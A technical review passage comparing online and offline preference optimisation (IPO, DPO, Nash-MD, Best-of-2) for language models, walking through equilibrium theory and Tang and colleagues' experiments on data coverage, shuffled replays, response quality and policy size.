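### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A policy can keep oscillating around an equilibrium without converging to it. Suppose developers ran offline IPO to its optimum in rounds, each using a new dataset sampled from the previous round's policy. In the three-response example, starting from equal probabilities, A's probability would go from 33% to 67%, 38%, 25%, 38% and 53%, in slowly shrinking swings around 39%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that more aggressive updates can make such swings permanent when preferences form a cycle.

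Online IPO takes small steps instead of training to the optimum each time, which helps, but the theoretical guarantees are mixed. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the average of all the policies in a run converges, while the latest policy may keep cycling. Developers need the latest policy, since storing and averaging thousands of language models is impractical. Munos and colleagues cite a proof by Shani and colleagues that the latest policy converges under essentially the same update rule. The speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any possible response, which is tiny for a language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also proves convergence for a form of self-play, but the proof may require a strong KL penalty. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reaches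 the equilibrium faster by taking two steps for every update, but its proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

### Why online DPO has a different solution

In DPO, a margin of h between two responses means a predicted win rate of σ(τh). Online DPO stops updating the policy when each response's predicted win rate against the current policy matches its actual win rate.

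The Nash equilibrium generally fails this test. At the equilibrium, τh is the difference between two win rates, so it cannot exceed 1. In the earlier example, judges prefer one response 80% of the time and τ = 0.1. IPO's margin of 3 implies a win rate of only 57%, and DPO needs a margin of 13.9 to match the 80%. If these are the only two responses and the reference policy is uniform, online IPO would produce the preferred response about 20 times as often as the other, and online DPO about a million times as often. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the solutions coincide only when judges are evenly split. The solutions also coincide when preferences form a perfectly symmetric cycle and the reference policy is uniform, because both methods then give every response the same probability.

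When preferences are close to even, online DPO and online IPO differ mostly in scale. DPO requires a margin about four times as large as IPO does, so online DPO behaves roughly like online IPO with a quarter of the penalty. The gap between the two margins widens as preferences become lopsided.

Unlike IPO, DPO keeps the same target when sampling moves online, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the sampling policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the policy that solves the reinforcement learning problem also solves offline DPO, whichever sampling policy is used, and is a stationary point of online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues point out that if the dataset omits some responses, offline DPO has infinitely many solutions, including policies that give almost no probability to any response in the dataset.

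### Sampling from a mixture

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent that lies between the current policy and the reference policy. Its probabilities are proportional to

π(y)^(1−β) × π_ref(y)^β

where β is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium when it trains against this opponent, at a rate that does not depend on the reference policy's smallest probability.

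Calandriello and colleagues combined the mixture of the current and reference policies with the IPO loss and called the result IPO-MD. Both responses in each pair come from the mixture, so the training is slightly off-policy. With β = 0 the method is online IPO, and with β = 1 all the responses come from the reference policy. For values in between, the policy ends up as the best reply to the mixture under the KL penalty. The resulting mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game with a penalty of τ/(1−β), which is 14% larger than τ when β = 0.125.

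Sampling from this mixture exactly would mean adding up probabilities over every possible response. Calandriello and colleagues instead approximate it by mixing the two models' log-probabilities for the next token, rescaling them to give a probability distribution, drawing a token and repeating. The results can differ. If both models start with word a or word b equally often, they might have identical probabilities for what follows a, while after b one model continues with x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. With β = 0.5, mixing whole responses would raise the probability of a to 62.5%, because the models give different probabilities to the responses that begin with b. Mixing token by token leaves it at 50%, because the first step uses only the probabilities of a and b.

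### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods by training a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 pairs of Reddit summaries, judged the policy's responses. The loss used the preference model's probabilities, so a 55% preference changed the policy only slightly, whereas Guo and colleagues had given narrow and clear wins equal weight. Calandriello and colleagues chose the best settings for each method, trained it with three random seeds, and used PaLM 2 to compare the results on 2,000 prompts for each pair of runs.

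| Opponent | Online IPO preferred | IPO-MD preferred |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD (policy-gradient version) | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Policy gradient with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

The results varied by about 1 to 4 points between seeds, so online IPO and IPO-MD were effectively tied, and both were clearly better than the rest. The lead over the ordinary policy-gradient baseline is probably inflated, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline by its performance against the SFT model after 10,000 steps, but chose the other policies from up to 30,000 steps by their performance against the baseline.

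Calandriello and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that online IPO and IPO-MD came closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the settings make this doubtful. Online IPO did best with τ = 1. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the fixed-point formula then changes the relative probability of any two responses from its value under the SFT model by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Such a policy would still lose to the baseline at least 37% as often as the SFT model does. In a similar experiment by Munos and colleagues, the SFT model lost to a reinforcement learning policy 99% of the time, which would imply a loss rate of at least 36% for online IPO, but its actual loss rate was 21%. Either the policy had not converged to the equilibrium, or the code scaled log-probabilities differently from the formula.

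### How much of the gap the new target explains

The table compares only online methods. In an appendix, Calandriello and colleagues plot online and offline versions of DPO and IPO across a range of penalties, and the online versions perform far better. They say the setting strongly favours online training because the starting policy could already write good summaries, so it had good responses to learn from immediately. The prompts probably helped too, since the online runs trained on news articles like those in the test, while the only preference pairs Calandriello and colleagues describe for offline training are summaries of Reddit posts.

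The theory shows that online and offline IPO have different target policies, but this difference may not have caused the measured gap. The main reason for doubt is that online DPO also beat offline DPO by a wide margin, even though the two have the same target under the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences may depart from that model, but even then something other than the game must explain DPO's gain, because online DPO does not generally solve the game.

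Munos and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the opponent. They trained one policy by self-play and another against the fixed SFT model. Both runs used new responses and the same settings. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, the self-play policy won 78.9% of the time, so changing the opponent can matter a great deal even without an old dataset.

However, the self-play policy also beat the SFT model more often than the policy trained against that model did, by 98.3% to 94.3%. Unless self-play had moved much further from the reference policy, the policy trained against the SFT model probably did not fully optimize its own objective. A likely reason is that once a policy wins nearly every comparison with a fixed opponent, the results hardly distinguish its good responses from its best ones.

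## Online and offline training compared at equal distance from the starting model

In the two earlier DeepMind papers, moving training online also changed the labels or the prompts, so neither paper isolated the effect of training on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues designed their main experiment to remove these differences: the online and offline arms start from the same policy, use the same loss and get all their preference information from the same labelled pairs.

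### The golden model and the two arms

The design comes from Gao and colleagues, who used their gold reward model because they needed many more quality measurements than they could afford to buy from human labellers. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they ranked the one with the higher gold score first, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these rankings. Aouad and colleagues repeated the method in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

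Tang and colleagues applied it to both kinds of training, in the following steps.

1. Take a public dataset of prompts, each with two responses and a human label. They used four: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots.
2. Train an 11-billion-parameter model, the golden preference model, to predict the human labels.
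3. Have the golden model relabel every pair in the training data, and use only its labels from then on.
4. For the offline arm, train a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
5. For the online arm, first train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. Then have the policy write two new responses to each prompt, let the proxy rank them, and apply the same IPO loss.
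6. Have the golden model compare the policies from both arms with a fixed opponent.

The golden model never ranks a response that the policy writes during online training. This differs from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which had already plotted gold reward against KL divergence for offline DPO and for repeated rounds of online DPO. That paper found a better trade-off with each further round, but the rounds also added new preference data.

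Like Guo and colleagues' annotator, both preference models tend to favour the response in one position, even after training on pairs in random order. When Tang and colleagues picked the winner by showing each pair in only one order, online training easily exploited this bias, so they too had the models judge each pair in both orders.

The table shows the settings for each arm.

| | Offline arm | Online arm |
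|---|---|---|
| Responses | The dataset's pairs | Two new responses per prompt |
| Judge | Golden model, before training | Proxy model, during training |
| Learning rate | 0.000003, 0.00001 or 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| β | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 or 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Pairs per step | 32 | 32 |

### Why the comparison uses KL divergence

Comparing online and offline training after the same number of steps would make the result depend on arbitrary settings. A higher learning rate moves the policy further at each step. A stronger KL penalty holds the policy back, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training can then take more steps to reach the same distance. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Because quality rises and then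 falls in both kinds of training, one policy could still be short of its peak when the other is well past its own.

Like Gao and colleagues, Tang and colleagues treat KL divergence from the SFT policy as the budget, and they compare the quality that online and offline training reach at the same divergence. Comparing at equal compute would be most useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but they chose not to make compute their main concern.

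The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived gives some support for this choice. In their result, the useful distance from the starting model depends on the number of comparisons. Both arms here learn from the same pairs, so the useful distance should be about the same in each.

To estimate the divergence, Tang and colleagues draw 256 prompts from the training set and have the policy write one response to each. At every token of a response, they take the trained policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and the SFT policy's probabilities, and calculate the KL divergence between the two exactly. They add these values up over the response and average the totals over the prompts. (Their printed definition has the ratio of the two policies upside down, but the estimator is the right way round.)

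Calculating each token's divergence exactly makes the estimate less noisy. In the earlier example, where training shifts the probabilities of two answers from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the exact calculation gives 0.19 whichever answer the policy samples. The log-ratio of the sampled answer alone would be 0.47 for the first answer and −0.92 for the second, so it would have to be averaged over many samples.

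Quality is each policy's win rate against the fixed opponent on the same 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. The opponent was trained with online IPO, using the golden model instead of the proxy. Its training signal was more accurate than that of either the online or offline policies, so it shows what online training could achieve with a perfect judge. A strong opponent also keeps the win rate sensitive to differences between policies.

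### What the curves show

Tang and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence, with one point for each saved checkpoint. On all four datasets, the win rate rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, for both online and offline training. Online policies generally have higher win rates than offline policies at the same divergence, and their peak is higher on every dataset. The difference in peaks is clear on summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

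The researchers call the gap statistically significant but don't name a test. With 2,048 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the choice of prompts adds little noise. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, but that variation is unlikely to favour online training on all four datasets by chance.

The difference in tuning favors the offline arm, which makes the comparison conservative. The offline curve pools up to 18 combinations of learning rate, β and training length, while the online curve comes from one fixed combination. This gave the offline arm more chances to reach a high peak, including by luck. Plotting every checkpoint also helps the offline arm, because a comparison of final policies would miss peaks reached earlier in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*,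 offline policies with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

However, Tang and colleagues adapted the online settings partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on the summarisation task. Online training may therefore already have been close to its best on that dataset, which weakens the claim that the comparison is conservative. Tuning can't explain the large gap on helpfulness, because they did none for that task or the other two.

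Online training's lead at equal KL divergence needs more caution than its higher peak. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and there is a reason to expect more of these changes offline. The squared IPO loss contains a penalty on h², the squared margin between two responses. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues showed that when the policy generates both responses, this penalty pushes the policy in the same direction as a penalty on KL divergence would. When the responses come from a fixed dataset, the penalty limits changes only on that dataset's responses.

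Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the dataset contains only A and B. If training moves the policy to 10% A, 10% B and 80% C, the margin between A and B is still zero, so the offline loss is unchanged even though the KL divergence has risen to 0.46. In online training, this policy would generate C most of the time, so C's probability would enter the loss.

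In the summarisation runs for *Generalized Preference Optimization*, the offline penalty tracked KL divergence fairly well when β was large, but only loosely when β was small. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that this kind of misplaced regularisation causes the performance gap. Whether or not it does, the online loss directly controls the KL divergence on the horizontal axis, and the offline loss does not. This does not affect the comparison of peaks, because a policy's best win rate is the same however one measures its distance from the starting model.

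### Limits of the design

The most basic limitation is that no person judged the responses. The experiment uses the golden model in place of human judgement, so it cannot detect responses that the golden model scores highly but people would dislike. Gao and colleagues also warned that results from such a setting might not carry over to real ones because reward models tend to resemble one another. That concern applies here because the golden and proxy models both come from Google's T5 family. If they make the same errors, the proxy will predict the golden model's rankings of new responses better than it would predict people's, and the online arm will look better than it should. The labels are also unusually consistent, since the golden model always ranks a given pair the same way, while human labellers often disagree.

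Tang and colleagues also measured both win rate and KL divergence on training prompts, which limits the comparison. The proxy had been trained on pairs for these prompts, so it may have ranked new responses to them more accurately than responses to unfamiliar prompts. The offline arm had been trained on the same pairs, so it is hard to say which arm benefited more from the use of training prompts. The rise and fall is not an artefact of that choice, at least offline, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows the same pattern on separate evaluation prompts. That study has no online arm.

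The models were small even for 2024, and Tang and colleagues trained them on responses of up to 128 tokens. Size affects how badly a policy over-optimises. In the same study of direct methods, a 1-billion-parameter model moved far from its reference policy and began to over-optimise almost at once, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. The offline policies of Tang and colleagues were smaller than both. Gao and colleagues, however, used reinforcement learning and found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues also trained larger policies to test one of their hypotheses.

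Tang and colleagues used only IPO, but this choice did not disadvantage offline training. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, which used the same kind of golden judge and opponent for summarisation, found that DPO, IPO, SLiC and several other offline losses reached similar peak performance at similar KL divergences. The study of direct methods found IPO less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC. Using IPO may have favoured online training, since online IPO beat online DPO about 61% of the time in the earlier summarisation experiment. The gap between online and offline training could therefore be somewhat smaller for DPO.

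Online training also required more compute. In a run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, the policy generates 256,000 responses and the proxy, which must first be trained, processes each of the 128,000 pairs twice. According to *Humanline* (2025), online training generally has a higher performance ceiling but takes more compute and time and is less stable. More offline steps would probably not have closed the gap, because some offline runs were already five times as long as the online ones and performance eventually fell. But a developer could spend the money saved by training offline on a larger policy or more labelled pairs, and the experiment did not test whether that would be a better use of it.

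The starting policy probably made the gap smaller than it would often be in practice. Tang and colleagues pooled the four datasets and fine-tuned the policy on both responses of every pair, because they wanted it to write reasonable and varied responses rather than especially good ones. As a result, the offline pairs resembled the policy's own responses at the start of training. Developers who download a preference dataset usually get responses from other models, which are less like their own model's. But a policy that has learned from losing responses has a lot of room to improve, and the gap might be different with a stronger starting policy. Tang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

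The online arm also never updated its judge. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate how much regular updates might help. If developers retrained the proxy on fresh gold labels k times at equal intervals, and the curve's constants did not change, the final gold score would rise by b × d × log k, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and b is the constant that governs over-optimisation. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k. Still, it suggests that an online system with fresh labels could do considerably better than the one Tang and colleagues tested.

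### Five hypotheses

Tang and colleagues proposed five explanations for the gap. They chose explanations that further experiments could test, and did not consider the list complete.

1. **Data coverage:** online training draws on a more diverse set of responses, because the policy keeps changing as it writes them.
2. **Data quality:** offline training suffers because a mediocre policy wrote the dataset's responses.
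3. **Ranking accuracy:** the proxy preference model is better than the offline policy at telling which response in a pair is preferred, and a policy that ranked pairs better would also write better responses.
4. **Loss function:** the problem lies in losses that push a winner up relative to a loser, and not in the use of offline responses.
5. **Policy size:** the gap disappears when the policy is large enough.

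## Testing whether data coverage explains the gap

According to the data coverage hypothesis, online training performs better because it draws on more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues use "coverage" loosely to mean the range of responses in a dataset. The theorems in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) require a stricter condition, which limits how much more probable any response can be under the policy than in the dataset.

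If data coverage explains the gap, an offline policy should do as well as an online one when it trains on the same responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair of responses that an online run produced and using them as an offline dataset.

### Active and passive learners

The idea for the test came from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which mostly studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. In its "tandem learning" setup, an active agent played the games and a passive agent trained only on the active agent's experience. The two agents had the same architecture and trained on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the active one.

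The agents' networks had started from different random weights, and after long training on identical data they still chose different moves in more than 75% of game situations on average. Ostrovski and colleagues blame errors about moves that are rare in the data. An active agent that overrates a bad move will try it and see the result, while a passive agent never gets that correction.

Starting from the same weights did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on games that the original went on playing. The copy began as a good player and learned from data that its own starting policy had produced, yet its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. Letting the passive agent generate 10–20% of its training data reduced the gap substantially, and letting it generate half removed the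 gap.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robot control, in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. One passive agent replayed the active agent's batches in their original order, and another sampled at random from everything the active agent had saved. Both did worse than the active agent, and the one that kept the original order often did worst. The order evidently didn't help a learner that had started from different weights and was changing differently during training.

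In a simple maze task, the two passive agents went wrong by taking routes that the saved data covered much less thoroughly than the active agent's route. Places on the active agent's final route appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with about 55 and 37 times for the passive agents' routes.

### Replaying an online run

Tang and colleagues first trained an offline policy on the online run's 128,000 pairs, in their original order and with the proxy's rankings. This policy started from the same SFT weights as the online policy, unlike the passive agents in the original tandem experiment. Each update depends only on the current weights and the current batch, so the offline run should repeat the online run exactly.

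Training statistics such as the loss agreed between the two runs to within about 0.1% for most of training. The difference grew slowly, and the losses could be visibly different by the end, but the final policies had similar win rates. Tang and colleagues attribute the drift to small numerical differences that modern hardware introduces even when the program and data are identical.

Getting the learning curves this close took considerable effort. In earlier attempts they diverged drastically, sometimes because the same text had been split into different tokens and sometimes because an interrupted job had lost one or two batches.

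The replay is a control. It shows that the saved responses and the proxy's rankings are enough to produce a policy as good as the online one, without any new responses. If performance falls when the same pairs come in a different order, the order must be the cause.

### The same pairs in random order

Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. Performance fell back towards that of ordinary offline training, leaving a significant gap to online training. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this gap, since they again pooled runs with several learning rates and values of β.

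The small improvement over ordinary offline training is harder to interpret because the golden model labelled the ordinary offline pairs, while the less accurate proxy labelled the shuffled ones. If the new responses helped but the worse labels did harm, the experiment understates the value of coverage. The comparison with online training doesn't have this problem because both use the same pairs and labels.

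Before shuffling, each training step uses pairs generated by the policy at that step. After a complete shuffle, the pairs can come from any step, and the average distance is about 1,300 steps, a third of the run. Near the start, most pairs come from later policies and contain responses the SFT model would seldom generate. Near the end, most come from earlier policies, whose responses the trained policy may have largely stopped generating.

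Each update in online training uses only responses that the policy has just generated, and later updates can undo the policy's fit to responses it no longer produces. A shuffled run trains the policy to fit responses from every stage at once. The order might not matter much if training continued until it minimised the total loss over all 128,000 pairs, which is the same in any order, but online training does not optimise that total.

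### How much disorder training can tolerate

Tang and colleagues also shuffled the pairs to different degrees. With slight shuffling, the win rate at a given KL divergence stayed close to that of online training, but it dropped clearly with heavier shuffling. Responses from a slightly different version of the policy were therefore good enough, but those from a very different version weren't.

This result is compatible with the failed replays, where losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge, if different training paths can lead to equally good policies. A replay succeeds only if it follows the original path, whereas the shuffling experiment measures how good the resulting policies are.

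The tolerable delay probably depends on how fast the policy is changing. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A copy of the policy, updated at fixed intervals, generated the responses. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval, so doubling the interval meant halving the learning rate. They measured sudden collapse, not a gradual loss of quality. Still, a delay of 100 steps at a low learning rate can leave the responses closer to the current policy than a delay of 10 steps at a high one.

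For a developer, this means a dataset has to match the policy learning from it and keep matching as the policy changes. Variety alone won't achieve this. The shuffled dataset contains responses close to those of every policy in the online run, but only a small share of each batch is close to the current policy.

In the Atari experiments, the gap closed when half of the training data came from the agent itself, which suggests that a partial match can be enough. The same share may not work for language models, which start from a good policy and are trained with a penalty that keeps them near it. Many developers already rely on an approximate match. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, systems that generate responses and train at the same time are built on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough for stable learning.

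### The exception on Chatbot Arena

On the Chatbot Arena conversations, the policies trained on shuffled data came much closer to the online policies. Tang and colleagues concede that, allowing for random variation in training and evaluation, the order of the data may not matter much there as long as the dataset contains the right responses.

The difference in peak performance between online and ordinary offline training was already small on this task, so there was less to explain. The source of the original responses may also matter. They came from many chatbots, some far larger than a 770-million-parameter policy. Replacing them with a small model's own responses may have removed a mismatch with the policy that was less serious on the other tasks. Tang and colleagues did not test this, and fine-tuning the policy on the Arena responses beforehand should have reduced the mismatch.

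A single task in which coverage explains most of the gap is enough to disprove the claim that coverage never matters.

### Training only on the winner

To see whether the results depended on IPO's contrast between winner and loser, Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss called Best-of-2, which is simply

−log π(y_w|x)

The policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and the policy trains only on that one, as if it were an example of a good response. In the offline version, the policy trains only on the preferred responses in the dataset.

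Ordinary offline training still did worse than online training on two of the three tasks. On Chatbot Arena the two differed little, with offline training slightly ahead at higher KL divergences. Unlike with IPO, policies trained on the shuffled data roughly matched the online policies over the range of KL divergences they reached, so for Best-of-2 the content of the dataset mattered much more than its order.

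A simple calculation for Best-of-2 suggests why the dataset's content would matter. If a judge ranks all responses consistently, the better of two responses from a policy beats a third from the same policy two times in three. Offline Best-of-2 trains a policy to copy the better response in each pair, so when the dataset's responses resemble those of the SFT policy, its target is a win rate of about 67% against that policy. Online Best-of-2 can repeat this improvement because the next pair comes from the improved policy. The shuffled dataset includes winners from all stages of that process.

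But those later winners are better as well as different, so shuffled data may have succeeded under Best-of-2 because it supplied good responses that ordinary offline training lacked, rather than because it added variety.

The losing responses most likely explain why random order hurt IPO and not Best-of-2. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple method that subtracts a baseline from each response's reward, then makes responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The choice of baseline affects the average update only when another policy writes the responses. In that case, training improves on the other policy if the baseline is below that policy's average reward, but can quickly narrow the trained policy to very few responses if the baseline is at or above that average. Arnal and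 colleagues conclude that off-policy training should rely more on good responses than on bad ones, because a policy has less to learn from mistakes it was unlikely to make.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the asymmetry between good and bad examples in a similar method. Training on good examples moves the policy towards the model that generated them, while training on bad ones moves it away from that model without limit. IPO's target margin limits this movement, so the problem should be milder in IPO.

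Pushing down an improbable response can also shift probability from other words to the likeliest one, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Suppose that partway through a losing response, after it has diverged from the winner, the policy would continue with word A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. If another model wrote the response, the next word might be C. One full gradient step against C, applied directly to the scores behind these probabilities, changes them to about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. B loses more than half its probability, although it wasn't in the response. If the policy wrote the response itself, the next word would usually be A, and the same step against A would give about 88%, 11% and 1%. Best-of-2 never pushes a response down directly, so it avoids this problem.

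However, an experiment with delayed responses suggests the opposite. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a policy generate several batches at once and then train on them one after another, so later batches were increasingly out of date. Best-of-2 lost more performance than online DPO as the number of batches grew. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between winning and losing responses may have made DPO more robust.

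The two experiments' results may differ because their responses came from different policies. Delayed responses always come from an earlier and usually weaker policy, so copying the winners among them holds the current policy back. The shuffled dataset also contains responses from later, better policies, so copying its winners can improve the current policy. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

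Other losses might work even better with old data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation.

### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and judged them with the same 770-million-parameter proxy. For each size and training method, they took the 90th percentile of win rates across all runs as the best achievable performance, then divided it by the figure for online training at that size.

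On two of the three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably as the policies grew. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but much more slowly, and it might level off before closing. Results on Chatbot Arena were less clear, and the online and offline methods performed similarly with 3-billion-parameter policies.

Other changes came with the increase in size because Tang and colleagues had limited computing power.

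| | 770 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs per training step | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Passes through the data in supervised fine-tuning | 3–4 | about 1 | about ½ |

They also trained the larger policies for fewer steps. In a shorter online run, the policy has less time to change, so its first and last responses tend to be more alike and shuffling them creates less of a mismatch. This could explain some of the apparent benefit of size. But the larger policies peaked at about the same KL divergence as the small ones, which suggests that they had moved a similar distance. That evidence is fairly weak, because policies of different sizes start from different SFT models and their KL divergences aren't strictly comparable.

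Keeping the same proxy may also have made the gaps look smaller. An 11-billion-parameter policy learned from rankings by a proxy less than a tenth of its size, and the proxy's mistakes limit what online training can achieve. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger proxy would raise peak online performance and widen the gap again.

Independent evidence does support an effect of size. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters by online DPO. They generated up to 64 batches at once, so later updates used responses from an older version of the policy. The smallest policy did much worse at some of the longer delays, while the largest stayed close to its best result even at 64 batches. Enlarging the reward model did not make training more robust to old responses. In the Atari study's smaller follow-up tasks, wider networks also reduced the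 gap between active and passive agents, but deeper networks increased it.

The experiments show that coverage alone does not explain the gap for IPO at small scale, but it explains more of the gap for Best-of-2 and for larger policies.

### What the policy learns last

Shuffling changes how well the responses match the policy, but it also changes which responses the policy trains on last. In the original order, the last 1,000 steps use pairs from the final quarter of the run. After shuffling, about three-quarters of the pairs in those steps come from earlier and mostly weaker policies. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ending on such pairs could be counterproductive. If so, the quality of these last responses may explain some of the damage from shuffling.

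Partial shuffling can't separate these explanations, because more shuffling both moves the responses further from the current policy and brings more early pairs into the final steps.

The Best-of-2 result counts against the idea that weak responses near the end of training cause most of the performance loss. Best-of-2 trains a policy to copy winning responses, so weak responses should harm it more than a policy that only learns which of two responses is better. Yet Best-of-2 performed well on the shuffled data. A more direct test would shuffle the data from the first three-quarters of the run and leave the last quarter in order. If performance recovered, what the policy learns last would matter more than a close match between the data and the policy throughout training.

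### Why the shuffled dataset is not a practical remedy

Even where shuffled data works well, it is of little use to a developer who wants to avoid online training, because the dataset exists only after an online run has finished. By then the developer has trained the proxy, collected 256,000 responses and obtained an online policy that is usually better than any policy trained on the shuffled data.

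The developer also could not count on reusing the saved pairs for a different model. The new model would start from different weights, and the tandem experiments give reason to doubt that even keeping the pairs in their original order would help it. Reuse looks more promising with Best-of-2 or a large policy, but Tang and colleagues always trained on shuffled data from policies of the same kind.

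The tolerance for small amounts of disorder is more useful in practice because it lets a developer generate responses in batches and train on each batch for a while before generating more. Later experiments measured how long a developer can wait between batches.

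## Testing whether better or closer responses help offline training

Tang and colleagues' second hypothesis is that the mediocre responses often found in offline datasets limit how well offline training works. Training with a direct loss is much like supervised fine-tuning on the winners with an added push away from the losers, so a policy that learns from mediocre winners should end up mediocre. The proxy preference model in online training learns from the same responses but only has to rank them, so their poor quality might do less harm.

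### Pairs from a strong policy

To test the hypothesis, Tang and colleagues used the final policy of an online run, after 4,000 steps, to write two new responses to each prompt in the dataset. The golden model ranked each pair. The researchers then trained the SFT policy offline on the ranked pairs for 20,000 steps, at several learning rates.

Training on the new pairs gave no better results than training on the original ones. The trained policy was only slightly better than the SFT policy, and its win rate stayed low even as its KL divergence grew. The policy that generated the dataset was far better than any policy trained on it, so better responses alone do not close the gap between online and offline training.

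This result contradicts the closed-form solution for offline IPO, which reweights the SFT policy's responses according to how often each one beats the dataset's author. Tang and colleagues interpret the formula as predicting that the trained policy will improve on the author. If the author is much better than the SFT policy, the KL penalty may keep the trained policy below the author, but the formula still predicts a large gain over the SFT policy. For example, suppose 5% of the SFT policy's responses are as good as the author's and win half the time, while the rest never win, giving the SFT policy a 2.5% win rate against the author. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the good responses by e⁵, or about 148. The optimal policy would then write a good response 89% of the time and win 44% of comparisons.

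Tang and colleagues suspect that the formula fails because it assumes the policy that generated the responses gives every possible response a nonzero probability. In practice, a strong policy's responses cover a small part of the possible responses and may leave out nearly everything the SFT policy tends to generate.

Suppose the SFT policy writes a mediocre response 98% of the time and two good ones, A and B, 1% of the time each. The strong policy's dataset contains only A and B, with A as the winner. IPO's loss reaches zero at a margin of 5, which the policy can achieve by writing A 1.99% of the time and B 0.01%, while still writing the mediocre response 98% of the time. The policy has learned to prefer A to B, but no pair in the dataset compares either of them with the mediocre response.

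*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that a response missing from the dataset keeps exactly the same probability during DPO training. This is an idealisation, since *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that offline training can move probability to responses outside the dataset, which may be good or bad.

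### Quality, contrast and closeness

The strong policy's pairs differ from the original ones in quality, but they are also much less like what the SFT policy writes. Tang and colleagues therefore built two more datasets from checkpoints of the online run, again ranked by the golden model. The original pairs are roughly equivalent to pairs in which the SFT policy wrote both responses, because it had been fine-tuned on both responses of every pair.

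| Who wrote the two responses | Quality | Contrast | Close to the SFT policy | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy and SFT policy (original pairs) | Lowest | Small | Both | Hard to beat |
| SFT policy and step 800 | Low to middling | Large | One | About as good, varying by task |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Middling to high | Large | Neither | Worse |
| Step 4,000 and step 4,000 | Highest | Small | Neither | Barely better than the SFT policy |

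The main test of response quality compares the top and bottom rows, which both have little contrast between paired responses. The much better responses in the bottom row did not help. The best test of contrast compares the bottom two rows. Replacing one of the step-4,000 responses with a step-800 response makes the two responses in a pair more different, but this did not improve the results either.

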